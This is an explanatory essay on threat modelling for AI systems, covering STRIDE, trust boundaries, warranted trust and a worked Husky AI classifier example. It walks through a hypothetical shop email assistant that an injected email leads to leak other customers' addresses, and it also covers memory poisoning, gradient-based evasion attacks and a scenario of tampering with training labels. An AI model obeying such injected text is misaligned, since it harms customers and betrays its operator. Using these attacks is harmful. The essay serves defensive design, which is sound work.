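# Threat Modelling for AI Systems and the Trust It Can Support

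## What a threat model is and how it bears on trust

Threat modelling is a procedure from security engineering that teams use to work out how a system could fail or be attacked and what to do about it, preferably while the design is still easy to change. The resulting threat model is a written account of the system, what could go wrong with it, who could cause it, and the measures the team takes in response. Teams now apply the procedure to AI systems too, and the threat model may be read by people who had no part in writing it, such as a manager deciding whether to deploy the system, a customer, or a regulator. Whether it gives them a reason to rely on the system depends on what it claims and on the evidence for those claims.

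A hypothetical online shop wants to answer customer email automatically. It builds an assistant on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. For each incoming message, ordinary code assembles a prompt (the full text given to the model) from the shop's standing instructions, the customer's email and any earlier correspondence. The model can then query the customer database and send a reply. Engineers call such a system an agent because it acts through tools, in this case the database and the mail server.

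### Four questions for the assistant

In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners reduce the work to four questions. A team asks "What are we working on?" and "What can go wrong?", then what it will do about each problem, and finally whether it has done a good enough job.

The shop's team can answer the first question with a sketch that shows where email comes in, how the code builds the prompt, which tables the assistant can read and where replies go. The question's wording also matters. In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) recounts refining the questions between 2006 and 2014. He prefers "working on" to "building" because it keeps a team focused on the part it can still change.

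Shostack phrases the question "What can go wrong?" without jargon so that people without security training can answer it too. Somebody might quote another customer's order number and receive that customer's address. An email might contain instructions for the assistant to look up strangers. The assistant might also invent a refund policy without an attacker being involved.

He offers four options for the response: mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to somebody else. The shop might mitigate the risk of a leak by limiting which records the assistant can read. It might eliminate another threat by cutting off access to payment details, if the assistant never needs them. It might accept the risk that some replies will sound stiff, and transfer the cost of a data breach to an insurer.

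The remaining question is about the quality of the job. In Shostack's own version, it is whether "we" did a good job. It began as a mechanical check of whether there was a diagram and whether the team had found threats, filed bugs and fixed them. The Manifesto's group added "enough" to help organisations that were just starting. Shostack sees the use of that, but objects that it is hard to say what good enough would be. This is awkward for trust, because the answer an outsider most wants comes from the team that did the work.

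### The basic vocabulary

An asset is anything worth protecting. The shop's assets include the customer records, the assistant's database password, and the integrity of the assistant's actions, which includes sending replies only where they should go. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, defined a threat as any potential occurrence, malicious or otherwise, that can have an undesirable effect on a system's resources. One customer's address reaching another customer is a threat to the shop, whether a thief arranges it or the model mixes up two orders. A vulnerability is the characteristic that makes the threat possible, such as a database account that can read every record when the assistant needs only the sender's. An attack is what a malicious person does to exploit the vulnerability.

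Practitioners use "threat" to mean either the attacker or the thing that might go wrong, as Shostack (2008) observed in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*. It helps to distinguish the threat, which is the event, from the threat source, which is the person, group, accident or system behaviour that could cause it.

Risk combines how likely a threat is with how much harm it would do. A leak of the whole customer table is rarer than a badly worded reply but far worse. A control makes a threat less likely or less harmful. For example, the shop could have the database return only the sender's own records, or have an employee approve every reply that contains personal data. The risk that remains once the controls are in place is the residual risk.

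A trust boundary is a line in the system where data or requests pass between parts that the designers trust to different degrees. Shostack describes the two sides as operating at different privilege levels. There is one boundary between the open internet, where anyone can write an email, and the prompt, and another between the assistant and the database. "Trust" here means the permissions the designers decide to give a part, not whether the part deserves them.

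### Where the method came from

Kohnfelder and Garg wrote their paper for Microsoft's own product teams. It came out in an internal journal on 1 April 1999 and, according to Shostack in *20 Years of STRIDE*, was not publicly available for over a decade. It sorts threats into six categories whose initials spell STRIDE: spoofing a user's identity, tampering with data, repudiation (doing something untraceably, so that one can later deny it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Designers were to look for each kind during the design phase. The paper already treated the vendor as a possible source of threats. Its list of dangers that software cannot completely remove includes trust abuse, in which a program from a trusted source, with Microsoft as the example, sends a user's profile back to the vendor without the user's confirmation.

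In December of the same year, the security writer Bruce Schneier described attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into steps and alternative routes. In the same article, *Attack Trees* (1999), he argued that the word "security" means nothing until one asks "Secure from whom?" and for how long.

Microsoft meanwhile made threat modelling part of its Security Development Lifecycle, the processes it applies to all products with significant security or privacy risks. By 2008 the method had four steps (draw a diagram, enumerate threats, mitigate them, verify the result), which closely match the four questions. One reviewer of Shostack's 2008 paper wanted evidence that these approaches were the right ones. Shostack replied that he claimed only that they were useful for the problems Microsoft had identified.

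Microsoft's first guidance for machine learning, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), followed in November 2019 as a supplement to the existing method. Its main novelty concerns trust boundaries: teams should assume that an attacker has already compromised the training data and its supplier. A learned model takes its behaviour from examples, so anyone who can slip examples into the data can change what the model does. In one of its cases, a company collects oil-futures data from a well-known, trusted website, which an attacker later breaches. The reviewers' checklist opens with "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" Most of the guidance concerns models that label or score an input, such as spam filters.

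### What changes when the system is an AI assistant

The shop's assistant does much more than label its input. *Threat modeling AI applications*, a post of 26 February 2026 on Microsoft's security blog, names three properties of generative and agentic systems that change threat modelling: nondeterminism, a bias towards following instructions, and expansion through tools and memory.

Nondeterminism means that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. If the shop sends its assistant the same test email a hundred times, a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs has about a 90% chance of never appearing (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90, if the runs are independent). The team therefore has to reason about a range of behaviour, including rare, severe failures, whereas with conventional code it can often trace a single path.

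The bias towards following instructions causes trouble because a language model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text. For example, a stranger might email a shop's AI assistant about a late parcel and end the message with an instruction to look up the last ten orders and include the addresses in the reply. The shop's code pastes the whole message into the prompt. Nothing in the format reliably separates the shop's instructions from the stranger's, and on some runs the model complies. It queries the database with its own valid password, the database returns ten addresses, and the mail server sends them out, with every conventional component working as designed.

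Security engineers call this prompt injection, meaning text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types into the model's own interface, and indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads while working, like this email. Databases had a related problem, SQL injection, in which visitors typed database commands into web forms. Programmers learned to send commands and data separately, so that the database never interpreted a visitor's text as a command. Language models have no equally firm separation between instructions and data. Microsoft recommends marking untrusted content and keeping it apart from system instructions, but it also recommends limiting what the model may do, on the assumption that the model will sometimes misinterpret its input.

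How much harm an injected sentence does depends on what the assistant can access and do. If the model could only draft text for an employee, the result would be an odd draft. If it can read a database and send mail, the result is a data leak. If the assistant also keeps a memory between conversations, the sentence could stay there and affect a reply to somebody else a week later. The NCC Group analyst nccdavid (2024) points out in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* that a model can be an asset, a control and a threat actor in the same threat model. The shop has paid for its model and wants to protect it, may use it to screen abusive messages, and has to plan for the possibility that it follows a stranger's instructions.

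Threat modelling allowed for residual risk before it was applied to AI. Microsoft's own 2008 method let teams accept a risk, and Kohnfelder and Garg thought it reasonable in many cases to leave denial-of-service threats unaddressed. Microsoft's post therefore overstates the break with older practice when it says that traditional threat modelling assumes teams can mitigate risks completely. The less familiar difficulty is that one component of an AI system both reads a stranger's email and decides what to do next.

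### Trust, trustworthiness and warranted trust

Suppose the shop's head of customer service reads the threat model and then trusts the assistant enough to let it send replies unsupervised. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) precisely distinguishes trusting an AI system from being right to trust it.

Jacovi and colleagues treat trust as an attitude of the person who relies on a model. She trusts the model to keep a contract, meaning a stated commitment about its behaviour, if she perceives it as capable of keeping that contract and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. If she perceives no risk, the question of trust does not arise. Trustworthiness is a property of the model, which is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. Jacovi and colleagues insist that the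 contract be explicit. The shop's assistant shows why, since it may be trustworthy for answering delivery questions but quite untrustworthy for keeping addresses private.

Trust in a model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this by measuring someone's trust, changing how trustworthy the model is, and measuring their trust again. Suppose the head of customer service trusts the assistant because it writes fluently. If a developer removed the restriction on the database account, she would be just as confident as before. Her trust is unwarranted by this definition, even if the restriction stays in place and no address ever leaks. If she relies instead on a weekly test that tries to extract other customers' records, removing the restriction would change the test result and therefore her confidence.

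The same test applies to a threat model. A document that would read the same whether or not anybody had built the controls cannot warrant trust, however thorough it looks. Microsoft lists users' trust among the assets a team should protect. This advice needs to distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust, because a team could protect unwarranted trust with a friendlier tone.

The definition is stricter than the everyday idea of trusting something the right amount. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that not all appropriate trust is warranted. A person can rely on a good system for bad reasons and still get good results. Even when a system is perfectly safe, people are likely to accept it blindly or reject it entirely if nobody with a stake in it understands it, according to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026).

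In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) doubt that matching trust to trustworthiness works outside well-defined problems, because it needs a stable standard of correctness and a known set of goals and outcomes. In their example, a decision aid correctly recommends the shorter of two paths to a hiker. A storm breaks, the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips and injures her head. The advice was right, but the decision was poor because path length was the wrong thing to ask about. Benk and Sokol are writing about AI that advises people, not about security, but their concern also applies to threat models. The shop can test the contract "keeps other customers' addresses private", but "serves customers well" is much harder to define. A threat model that covers the privacy contract may make its readers feel better about the assistant in general.

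### The kind of claim a threat model supports

"The assistant is secure" fails Schneier's question, since it leaves out from whom. A usable claim for the shop would run more like this:

> An outsider who can only send email cannot make the assistant disclose another customer's record. This assumes that the database returns only the verified sender's records, that the mail system detects forged sender addresses, and that the attacker does not have an employee's password. The assistant may still give a customer wrong information about their own order, and the shop accepts that risk.

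Jacovi and colleagues would call the opening sentence the contract. Whether it holds depends heavily on the assumptions. If the mail system lets a forged address through, an attacker can write in another customer's name and get that customer's records from the database. Schneier valued attack trees partly because they make such assumptions explicit. His example is the email-encryption program PGP, whose security might depend on the assumption that nobody could successfully bribe its programmers.

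It also matters which component the claim depends on. Conventional code in the database enforces the shop's restriction. An engineer can inspect that code, and the restriction holds even when an injected instruction has taken over the model. If the shop had instead claimed that the model ignores instructions in emails, its evidence would be a success rate against whatever attacks someone had thought to try. In both cases, the threat model contains only the claim and the reasoning. The evidence has to come from inspection and testing, and a structured argument called an assurance case can link that evidence to the claim.

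Even a well-supported claim is not proof. *Threat Modeling*, a Microsoft article for software developers, says that a team that breaks a system into components and mitigates every threat to each can argue that the system is secure, but cannot prove it. Threats often appear only when systems are joined, because joining them violates an assumption that one of them relied on. Shostack's advice that each team keep to the part it is working on could miss such threats, though he hopes that teams will collaborate on the whole. If the shop later lets the assistant issue refunds, the claim about customer records may well still hold, but it does not cover what an email could now make the assistant do with the shop's money.

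## Describing the system, its assets and its attackers

A team can only find threats to the parts of a system it has described. The description usually consists of a diagram, a list of assets, the trust boundaries, the possible threat sources and the team's assumptions. Embrace The Red's 2020 security blog post *Threat modeling a machine learning system* is a small worked example. It covers Husky AI, a web service that decides whether a picture shows a husky. The post's author built the service and then set out to attack it.

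### Drawing Husky AI

A data flow diagram shows outside parties, processes, data stores and the data that moves between them. In Husky AI, the search engine Bing supplies the training pictures, which the system downloads over an encrypted connection and stores on disk. The author trains the classifier in a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines code with its results, and saves the trained model as a file. A web server uses the model to label pictures that visitors send to its public interface. Engineers administer the machines through SSH, an encrypted form of remote login.

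Software can start listing threats from the drawing alone. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool proposed 96 for Husky AI, many of them repetitive. To decide which ones matter, a team needs to know what it is protecting. The author named six core assets and recorded how well the system handled the threats to each:

| Asset | One threat to it | Recorded status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training, validation and test images | Somebody alters stored pictures to spoil the training | Partially mitigated |
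| Jupyter notebook | Somebody adds code that steals data | Mitigation "seems strong enough" |
| Stored model | Somebody copies it | Accepted risk |
| Public interface | Somebody searches for pictures that get the wrong label | Not mitigated |
| Bing access key | Somebody steals it | Partially mitigated |
| SSH access and keys | Somebody steals a key | Considered mitigated |

The stored model shows why listing assets also requires judging their value. The author accepted the risk that somebody would copy the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), and had kept them off GitHub only because of an upload limit. A company that sells access to its model would consider the same copying a serious loss.

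Trust boundaries come next. Pictures from the web cross one when they enter the training data, and visitors' pictures cross another at the public interface. Examining these boundaries reveals conventional threats as well as those specific to machine learning. One conventional threat is a malformed picture that could exploit a bug in the image-processing code and take over the machine. The author's notes propose processing pictures in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage, but it did not exist yet.

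Most entries describe the threat source only as "an attacker". This makes the threats hard to compare, because somebody who alters the stored pictures must first get into the machine, while anyone with a browser can try the public interface. A fuller list would separate visitors, people who publish pictures on the web, maintainers of the software libraries and engineers with SSH keys. It would also include accidents, such as a failed disk.

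The description ends with the assumptions. One threat on the list is that somebody uploads many wrongly labelled pictures to corrupt the classifier. The author marked it as not applicable because Husky AI does not learn from visitors' pictures. The threat was still worth recording, because that assumption would no longer hold if somebody later added a button for correcting the classifier's answers and used the corrections for training. The entry would then identify the threat to reconsider.

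### What an agent adds to the diagram

The online shop's email assistant needs all of this, plus several parts that Husky AI did not have. One is the code that assembles the prompt. If the assistant looks up the shop's returns policy before answering, it also needs a document store and a search step that copies relevant passages into the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The team should record who can write to the store, since a page that only staff can edit is a much safer source than a collection of customer reviews.

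Memory is a data store that the assistant both reads and writes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes the current conversation, stores that last for one session, stores that persist between sessions, and learned patterns of tool use. Chu argues that attacks through persistent memory are especially hard to notice. A planted note looks like a normal write when the agent saves it and like a normal read when it later does damage.

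Each tool needs two arrows on the diagram, one for the request and one for the result, because the result goes back into the prompt. According to Chu, agents typically take in tool results without any explicit label showing how much to trust them.

The diagram should also show which identity each tool acts under. The database can restrict the assistant to the sender's own records only if the code passes the sender's verified identity with each query. If the log lists every query under "assistant", the team cannot tell afterwards which email led to a given query.

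Chu also ranks the sources of instructions in a typical deployment. The developer comes first, then the operator who deploys the agent, then the user, and last the environment, which includes material the agent encounters, such as web pages and tool results. Indirect prompt injection works because most agents give the environment more authority than its rank allows. The shop's customers are hard to place in this ranking. A customer is a user with a legitimate request, but anyone can send an email, so its text deserves no more trust than a web page. The team has to decide what a sender may ask for, perhaps only the status of their own order.

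All these sources meet when the code assembles the prompt, which is why Microsoft's 2026 blog post on AI threat modelling calls that code a "first-class security boundary". Before assembly, ordinary software still tracks which text came from the shop and which came from a stranger. Afterwards, the origin of each sentence is at best a label that the model may ignore. Any step that retrieves, rewrites, stores or reuses text can lose the record of where it came from. Suppose the assistant summarises a stranger's email and saves the summary as a customer note, and next week's prompt includes that note under the heading "Shop records". The stranger's text now appears to come from the shop. A team whose diagram showed the assistant as a single box labelled "AI" would have no reason to look for this problem.

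Microsoft lists users' trust as an asset for a similarly practical reason. Its post says that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, and that failures there cause the most lasting damage, though it offers no evidence for the second claim. Listing trust still helps a team find threats that a list of databases and passwords would miss. If the assistant promises a refund that the shop will not pay, nobody has stolen anything and every server is still running, but the customer may have relied on the promise. An attacker could exploit the same reliance by making the assistant send customers to a fake payment page. "Trust" is too vague to test, so it is better to list specific events that must never happen, such as a reply that promises money the shop does not owe.

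### Describing an attacker

A threat model needs to describe the attacker in as much detail as the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which the US standards agency NIST publishes as AI 100-2, provides a vocabulary for this. Its taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, among other things.

An attacker may want to stop other people using a system (availability), make it produce the results the attacker wants (integrity), or extract information from it (privacy). With generative models, an attacker may also try to get past the owner's restrictions on the output (misuse).

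Capabilities are what the attacker can do to the system. For models that predict or label, the taxonomy has six:

- control of some of the training data
- control of the model's parameters
- control of the inputs it receives in use
- control of the source code
- the ability to send queries
- a limit on whether the attacker can also set the labels of training examples

For generative models it adds resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model reads while it works. This capability matters most for the shop because every email is such a resource.

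An attacker's knowledge of a model ranges from white-box, where they know everything, including its training data and architecture, to black-box, where they know little or nothing. Gray-box covers the cases in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Knowledge and capability don't always match, since an attacker may be able to read a model file but not change it.

With these terms, the shop can describe an attacker as a stranger who wants other customers' addresses, knows nothing about the model except what they can learn from its replies, and can write any email but cannot access the database directly. Chu adds persistence, which is whether the attacker tries once or keeps going for months. This matters a lot to the shop because a patient stranger can send a differently worded email every day.

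Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional computer attacks and accidental failures out of their taxonomy. It therefore doesn't cover the theft of an SSH key from one of Husky AI's engineers, although the thief could use the key to replace the whole model. A team needs to consider conventional attacks as well as those in the taxonomy.

### How access changes one attack

Evasion is a good attack for seeing how much access matters. The attacker changes an input, often only slightly, so that a model gives it the wrong label. Suppose somebody wants Husky AI to label a picture of a cat as a husky. Let x be the picture, written as a list of pixel values, and F(x) the label that the classifier gives it. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ that works:

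> minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to F(x + δ) = husky

Here ‖δ‖₂ measures the size of the change: square the change to each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root.

An attacker who has the weights can calculate the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel value on the model's raw score for "husky", s(x). One of the simplest methods, the fast gradient sign method, moves every value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score:

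> x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ s(x))

These small amounts add up. A colour picture of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 values. If each one affects the score by 0.0002 per unit, moving them all by 2 units, on a scale from 0 to 255, raises the score by about 4.9. That could well be enough to change the label, and a person would hardly see the difference. The attacker does this on their own computer, without querying Husky AI.

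Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate the gradient. If the service returns a confidence score, the attacker can change one value in the picture, submit it and see how the score changes. Doing this for every value in a 64 × 64 picture takes over 12,000 queries and gives only one estimate of the gradient. But recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries in total, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

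If the service returns only a label, most small changes to a picture don't change the output. The Boundary Attack avoids this problem by starting with a picture that already has the desired label, such as "husky". The attacker moves it step by step towards a picture of a cat and discards any step that loses the "husky" label.

An attacker who gets no feedback from the classifier can train a substitute model, alter a picture until it fools the substitute, and hope that it also fools the real one. This often works, because different models learn similar boundaries between classes, but it is not guaranteed to. A substitute for Husky AI would be fairly easy to train, since anyone can collect husky pictures from Bing. Evasion is impossible only if the attacker has no way to get a picture to the classifier.

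Two entries in Husky AI's threat list are connected. Embrace The Red suggests limiting how often visitors can send requests, which would slow down anyone searching for pictures that the model mislabels. In the same list, the risk that somebody copies the model is accepted. Anyone with a copy barely needs to send requests, so the limit gives little protection against them. Each decision looks reasonable separately, but a team should assess them together.

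Real attackers often manage without this mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. Prosecutors in a US unemployment fraud case said a man used wigs to get past face recognition. White-box analysis is still useful for testing a system against the worst case, but a team that describes only a mathematically skilled attacker may miss simpler attacks.

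### The attackers in research and the ones companies face

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) investigated whether real attackers have the access that research papers assume. Between April and July 2023, they asked 271 people who worked with AI in industry who could reach their training data, models, inputs and outputs. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, which white-box evasion requires. When model access was not required, the figure rose to 34.6%.

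Researchers also tended to assume a moderate number of queries, while companies usually allowed few or none, or set no limit. Of 11 papers on black-box evasion, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of respondents reported. Far more (36.5%) allowed no queries at all, 15–16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 15–16% set no limit. An attack that needs 500 queries also works wherever the limit is higher, so the mismatch is less serious than the 4.8% suggests. The survey's figures add up to about 24% of respondents allowing at least 1,000 queries.

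Most papers on poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, assumed the attacker could alter 10–30% of it. Grosse and colleagues used the share of training data from public sources as a rough measure of how much an outsider could alter, and found that companies usually took either a large share of their data from such sources or none. Almost three-quarters of respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data, but nearly half adapted a third party's model, which someone could have poisoned before it reached them.

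The answers depend on what respondents knew about their systems, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real exposure may be higher. The researchers also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The survey is now best read as a record of how companies used AI in mid-2023.

Asking who can query a model is no longer enough to identify its possible attackers, because a company could truthfully answer that no outsider can query its model and still run an agent that reads outsiders' documents. Vassilev and colleagues cover this case under "resource control". Chu's scheme covers it with the external attacker, who has no access to the system but can put content where the agent will find it. Chu also reports on MINJA, a 2025 attack that used only ordinary queries to plant entries in an agent's memory. It had a success rate of 98.2% at planting entries, which doesn't measure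 the harm that followed. Chu's own counts rest on one person's sorting of 116 papers and don't estimate how many deployed agents are exposed. To estimate that, a survey would need to find out who can write to everything an agent reads.

### How a false assumption hides a threat

A team rarely has time to verify everything it believes about access, so much of its description of the system consists of assumptions. In *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) gave 91 master's students and five experts the same data flow diagram of a service that delivers invoices and payslips. The participants wrote down 640 assumptions across 96 threat models. They used about 59% of these assumptions to exclude threats from further analysis.

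Excluding threats is often sensible, because considering every threat to every part of a diagram produces far more possibilities than a team can examine. But Van Landuyt and Joosen worried about how little people wrote down. Only about 30% of the assumptions explained their effect on the threat list. For example, a later reader can't tell from "Passwords are encrypted" which threats its author dropped. Only about 9% referred to an attacker, even indirectly. Many others supplied details that the diagram could not show, such as existing security measures or where the machines were. Van Landuyt and Joosen therefore advise against relying on data flow diagrams alone, and want teams to model attackers and trust explicitly.

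The study covered one system, and most participants were students who had two and a half hours. Time pressure may have encouraged them to exclude threats, although Van Landuyt and Joosen argue that industry works under the same pressure. The experts used an even larger share of their assumptions, about 74%, to exclude threats, but there were too few experts for a reliable comparison.

One assumption in the study was that "delivery status reports only contain information that is useless to attackers". But the reports show whether a recipient has received or read a document, and an attacker could use them to infer personal details or email addresses. Anyone who accepts the assumption has no reason to check who can read the reports. They leave the threat off the list, so nobody chooses or tests a control for it. A later reader of the threat model cannot tell whether the team missed the threat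 or investigated it and ruled it out. Van Landuyt and Joosen judged only 39 of the students' 602 assumptions implausible, but these came from 23 of the 91 students.

Their remedy is to record each assumption with the threats it excludes. Shostack's template for assumptions also records the impact if the assumption is wrong and who is following it up. The shop would list the threat of a stranger posing as a customer next to its assumption about forged sender addresses. If a test later showed that forged addresses get through, the team would know which threat to reconsider.

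An assumption can also be true but cover less than it seems to. Husky AI does not train on visitors' uploads, and encryption protects its training pictures on their way from Bing, but neither fact limits who can publish the pictures that Bing finds. Embrace The Red's published list has no entry for somebody posting misleading pictures on the web for Bing to find. Vassilev and colleagues describe a related attack, in which the attacker buys domains that a training dataset links to and replaces their content. In Husky AI's case, the misleading pictures would come from the genuine Bing service, over a connection that passes every check.

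## Finding threats with STRIDE and catalogues of known attacks

Once a team has finished its diagram, it has to work out what could go wrong at each point. It can start from general categories of harm, such as the six in STRIDE, or from a catalogue of attacks that others have carried out or described. Both approaches have problems when applied to AI systems.

### STRIDE one element at a time

A team could consider all six STRIDE threats at every element of its diagram, but that takes a long time, as *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) points out. Microsoft's version, STRIDE per element, shortens the work with a table of the threats that tend to affect each type of element:

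| Type of element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside party | x | | x | | | |
| Data flow | | x | | x | x | |
| Data store | | x | | x | x | |
| Process | x | x | x | x | x | x |

The pattern mostly makes sense. Somebody can pose as a customer, and a customer can deny having sent an email. An attacker can alter, read or block data, stored or in transit, but data has no privileges to raise. All six threats apply to a process, meaning code that is running.

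The table comes from experience with Microsoft's own products. Shostack traces it to Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard's unpublished analysis of past vulnerabilities, and does not claim that it suits everyone. The table concentrates on problems for which Microsoft issues updates, so a blank cell does not mean the threat is impossible. Shostack observes that "information disclosure by external entity" would describe some privacy problems. One example would be a delivery firm that leaks the addresses an online shop gives it.

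Repudiation also threatens data stores that are logs, because someone who deletes the entries can deny what they did. Shostack's 2014 version of the table has a question mark in the cell for repudiation of data stores, according to a copy on the website of Rose-Hulman, an engineering college. The shop should consider repudiation a threat to the log of its email assistant's database queries.

The assistant itself is a process, so the shop's team would look for all six threats:

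- Spoofing: another program sends requests to the mail server in the assistant's name.
- Tampering: somebody edits the assistant's standing instructions.
- Repudiation: the log lists every query under "assistant", so nobody can show which email led to it.
- Information disclosure: a reply contains another customer's address.
- Denial of service: thousands of long emails use up the budget for running the model.
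- Elevation of privilege: an email makes the assistant run a query that the sender has no right to run.

An injected email that extracts ten strangers' addresses belongs under both information disclosure and elevation of privilege, but listing the threat matters more than choosing a label. Microsoft's article for developers advises teams not to worry much about such labels and says a little redundancy is welcome.

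### What the number of cells implies

The table also lets a team estimate the work in advance. Take a system with 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. Each x in the table is a cell that the team has to examine for every element of that type:

> (10 × 6) + (7 × 3) + (27 × 3) + (2 × 2) = 60 + 21 + 81 + 4 = 166

Examining all 46 elements for all six threats would mean 276 cells. The table reduces this to 166, almost half of which are for data flows. At five minutes a cell, the team would need nearly 14 hours. The example is within the normal range, since Shostack says a typical diagram has between 10 and 150 elements.

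One cell can also contain several threats. *Threat Trees* (Shostack, 2014) provides branching diagrams of the ways an attacker could carry out each threat, arranged by type of element. A team works through the branches and discards those its assumptions rule out.

In the main part of *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, ten teams of master's students analysed a digital publishing system for newspapers. The average diagram had only 14.3 elements, or about 47 cells, yet the researchers counted an average of 214 applicable threats, between four and five per cell. At that rate, the example with 166 cells would have about 760. This figure is rough, because the number of threats per cell depends on the system and on which protections the team assumes.

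The student teams spent an average of 25.1 person-hours each, about half of it writing up what they found. None of them tried to list every threat. Scandariato and colleagues estimated that an exhaustive analysis would take one analyst up to 7 working days for the smallest diagram and up to 26 for the largest.

The teams kept the work manageable through "reduction", analysing similar elements only once. Suppose ten of the 27 flows in the example carry the same kind of log message over the same internal network. Treating them as one flow removes 27 cells and leaves 139. Under the rule in Microsoft's article, a team can merge elements that use the same technology and lie within the same trust boundary.

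Microsoft's rule needs care when a system contains a language model. The team should merge flows only if the same people can write what they carry. The shop's assistant might read order records and customer notes from the same database over the same connection, so the two flows look like good candidates for merging under the rule. But the notes may contain a stranger's text, like the email summary in the earlier example.

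STRIDE per element can also miss threats that arise only between components, however many hours analysts spend on it. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, a 2026 review, reports that analysts who applied STRIDE to an electricity-grid testbed found it effective for individual components but warned of this weakness. The shop's injected email is such a threat, since every conventional component works as designed. Somebody has to follow the text from one element to the next to see the problem.

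A variant called STRIDE per interaction partly addresses this by considering the sender, the flow and the receiver together. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) gives the example of a sensor that sends readings to a gateway with no logging, so the gateway can deny having received them. In a book the replication quotes, Shostack recommends the per-element version for beginners and calls the per-interaction version "too complex to use without a reference chart handy". The per-interaction version still considers only one exchange at a time, but the injected-email attack needs several.

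### STRIDE-AI: from a failing asset to a threat

A data flow diagram can show where training data is stored, but a security engineer may still not know how that data could go wrong. In *STRIDE-AI* (2021), Mauri and Damiani therefore start with the assets a machine-learning project produces. For each asset, they identify how it could fail, which security property the failure would violate, and which STRIDE threat corresponds to that property.

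The assets come from every stage of a model's life, from requirements to maintenance. Mauri and Damiani concentrate on data assets. A project collects raw data, labels some of it for training, and may add artificial variations. It keeps back validation data to check the model during training, and test cases to check it once it is in use. The model's outputs, which they call inferences, are also assets.

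Each asset can fail in its own way. Raw data fails if it does not represent the situation the model will face. Labelled data fails if somebody removes enough examples, adds enough false ones or changes enough labels. Validation data can be more fragile, because developers often stop training when the validation error rises too far, and a single altered example may be enough to stop it too early.

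The next step needs definitions of the security properties that make sense for a learned model. Mauri and Damiani propose six, one for each STRIDE threat:

| Property | What it means for a model | Threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authenticity | People can verify that the model produced a given output | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Unauthorised outsiders cannot change or add to the information that the model uses or generates | Tampering |
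| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced its output | Repudiation |
| Confidentiality | Using the model exposes only its input and output | Information disclosure |
| Availability | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise | Denial of service |
| Authorisation | Only authorised parties can send inputs and receive the outputs | Elevation of privilege |

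The definition of availability departs most from ordinary usage. If somebody corrupted a model's training data so badly that its answers were useless, Mauri and Damiani would call this a denial of service, even if the server still answered every request within a second.

They define confidentiality more formally. Let *f* be a labelled training set and *F* the model trained on it. Now replace one entry *e* with a random entry *r*, and train another model *F′* on the result:

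> f − {e} + {r}

*F* is confidential if someone who watches it work can infer no more about *e* than they could by watching *F′*. Since *F′* was trained without *e*, it cannot reveal anything that depends on *e* having been in the training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails badly by this standard. It gives each new input the label of the most similar training example, so it has to keep the whole training set. A company that deploys one on an outside service discloses its training data to that service.

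### Training labels worked through

Mauri and Damiani apply the method to a system at Lightsource, a European renewable-energy company. The system's model predicts equipment failures from measurements at power stations. A data logger card at each station signs the measurements cryptographically and sends them to the company's platform. The platform labels the training data and streams it to a separate platform that trains the model.

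The asset is this stream of labelled training data. Somebody could corrupt it by adding false examples or changing labels, so it needs integrity. It also needs authenticity, because each platform must be able to verify the other's identity. The corresponding threats are tampering and spoofing.

The analyst then works with the developers to establish how each threat could happen. An attacker could tamper with the examples in two ways, by adding some that did not come from Lightsource or by changing the labels on genuine ones. The analyst can rule out the first because the loggers sign their measurements, and an outsider cannot produce measurements with valid signatures.

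The signatures don't protect the labels, because the platform adds those afterwards. Suppose an attacker with access to the stream finds a run of voltage readings from just before a breakdown and changes its label from "failure" to "normal". Every signature is still valid, but the model learns from a false example. If the attacker does this often enough, the model may treat the warning signs of a breakdown as normal, so nobody sends an engineer when they appear.

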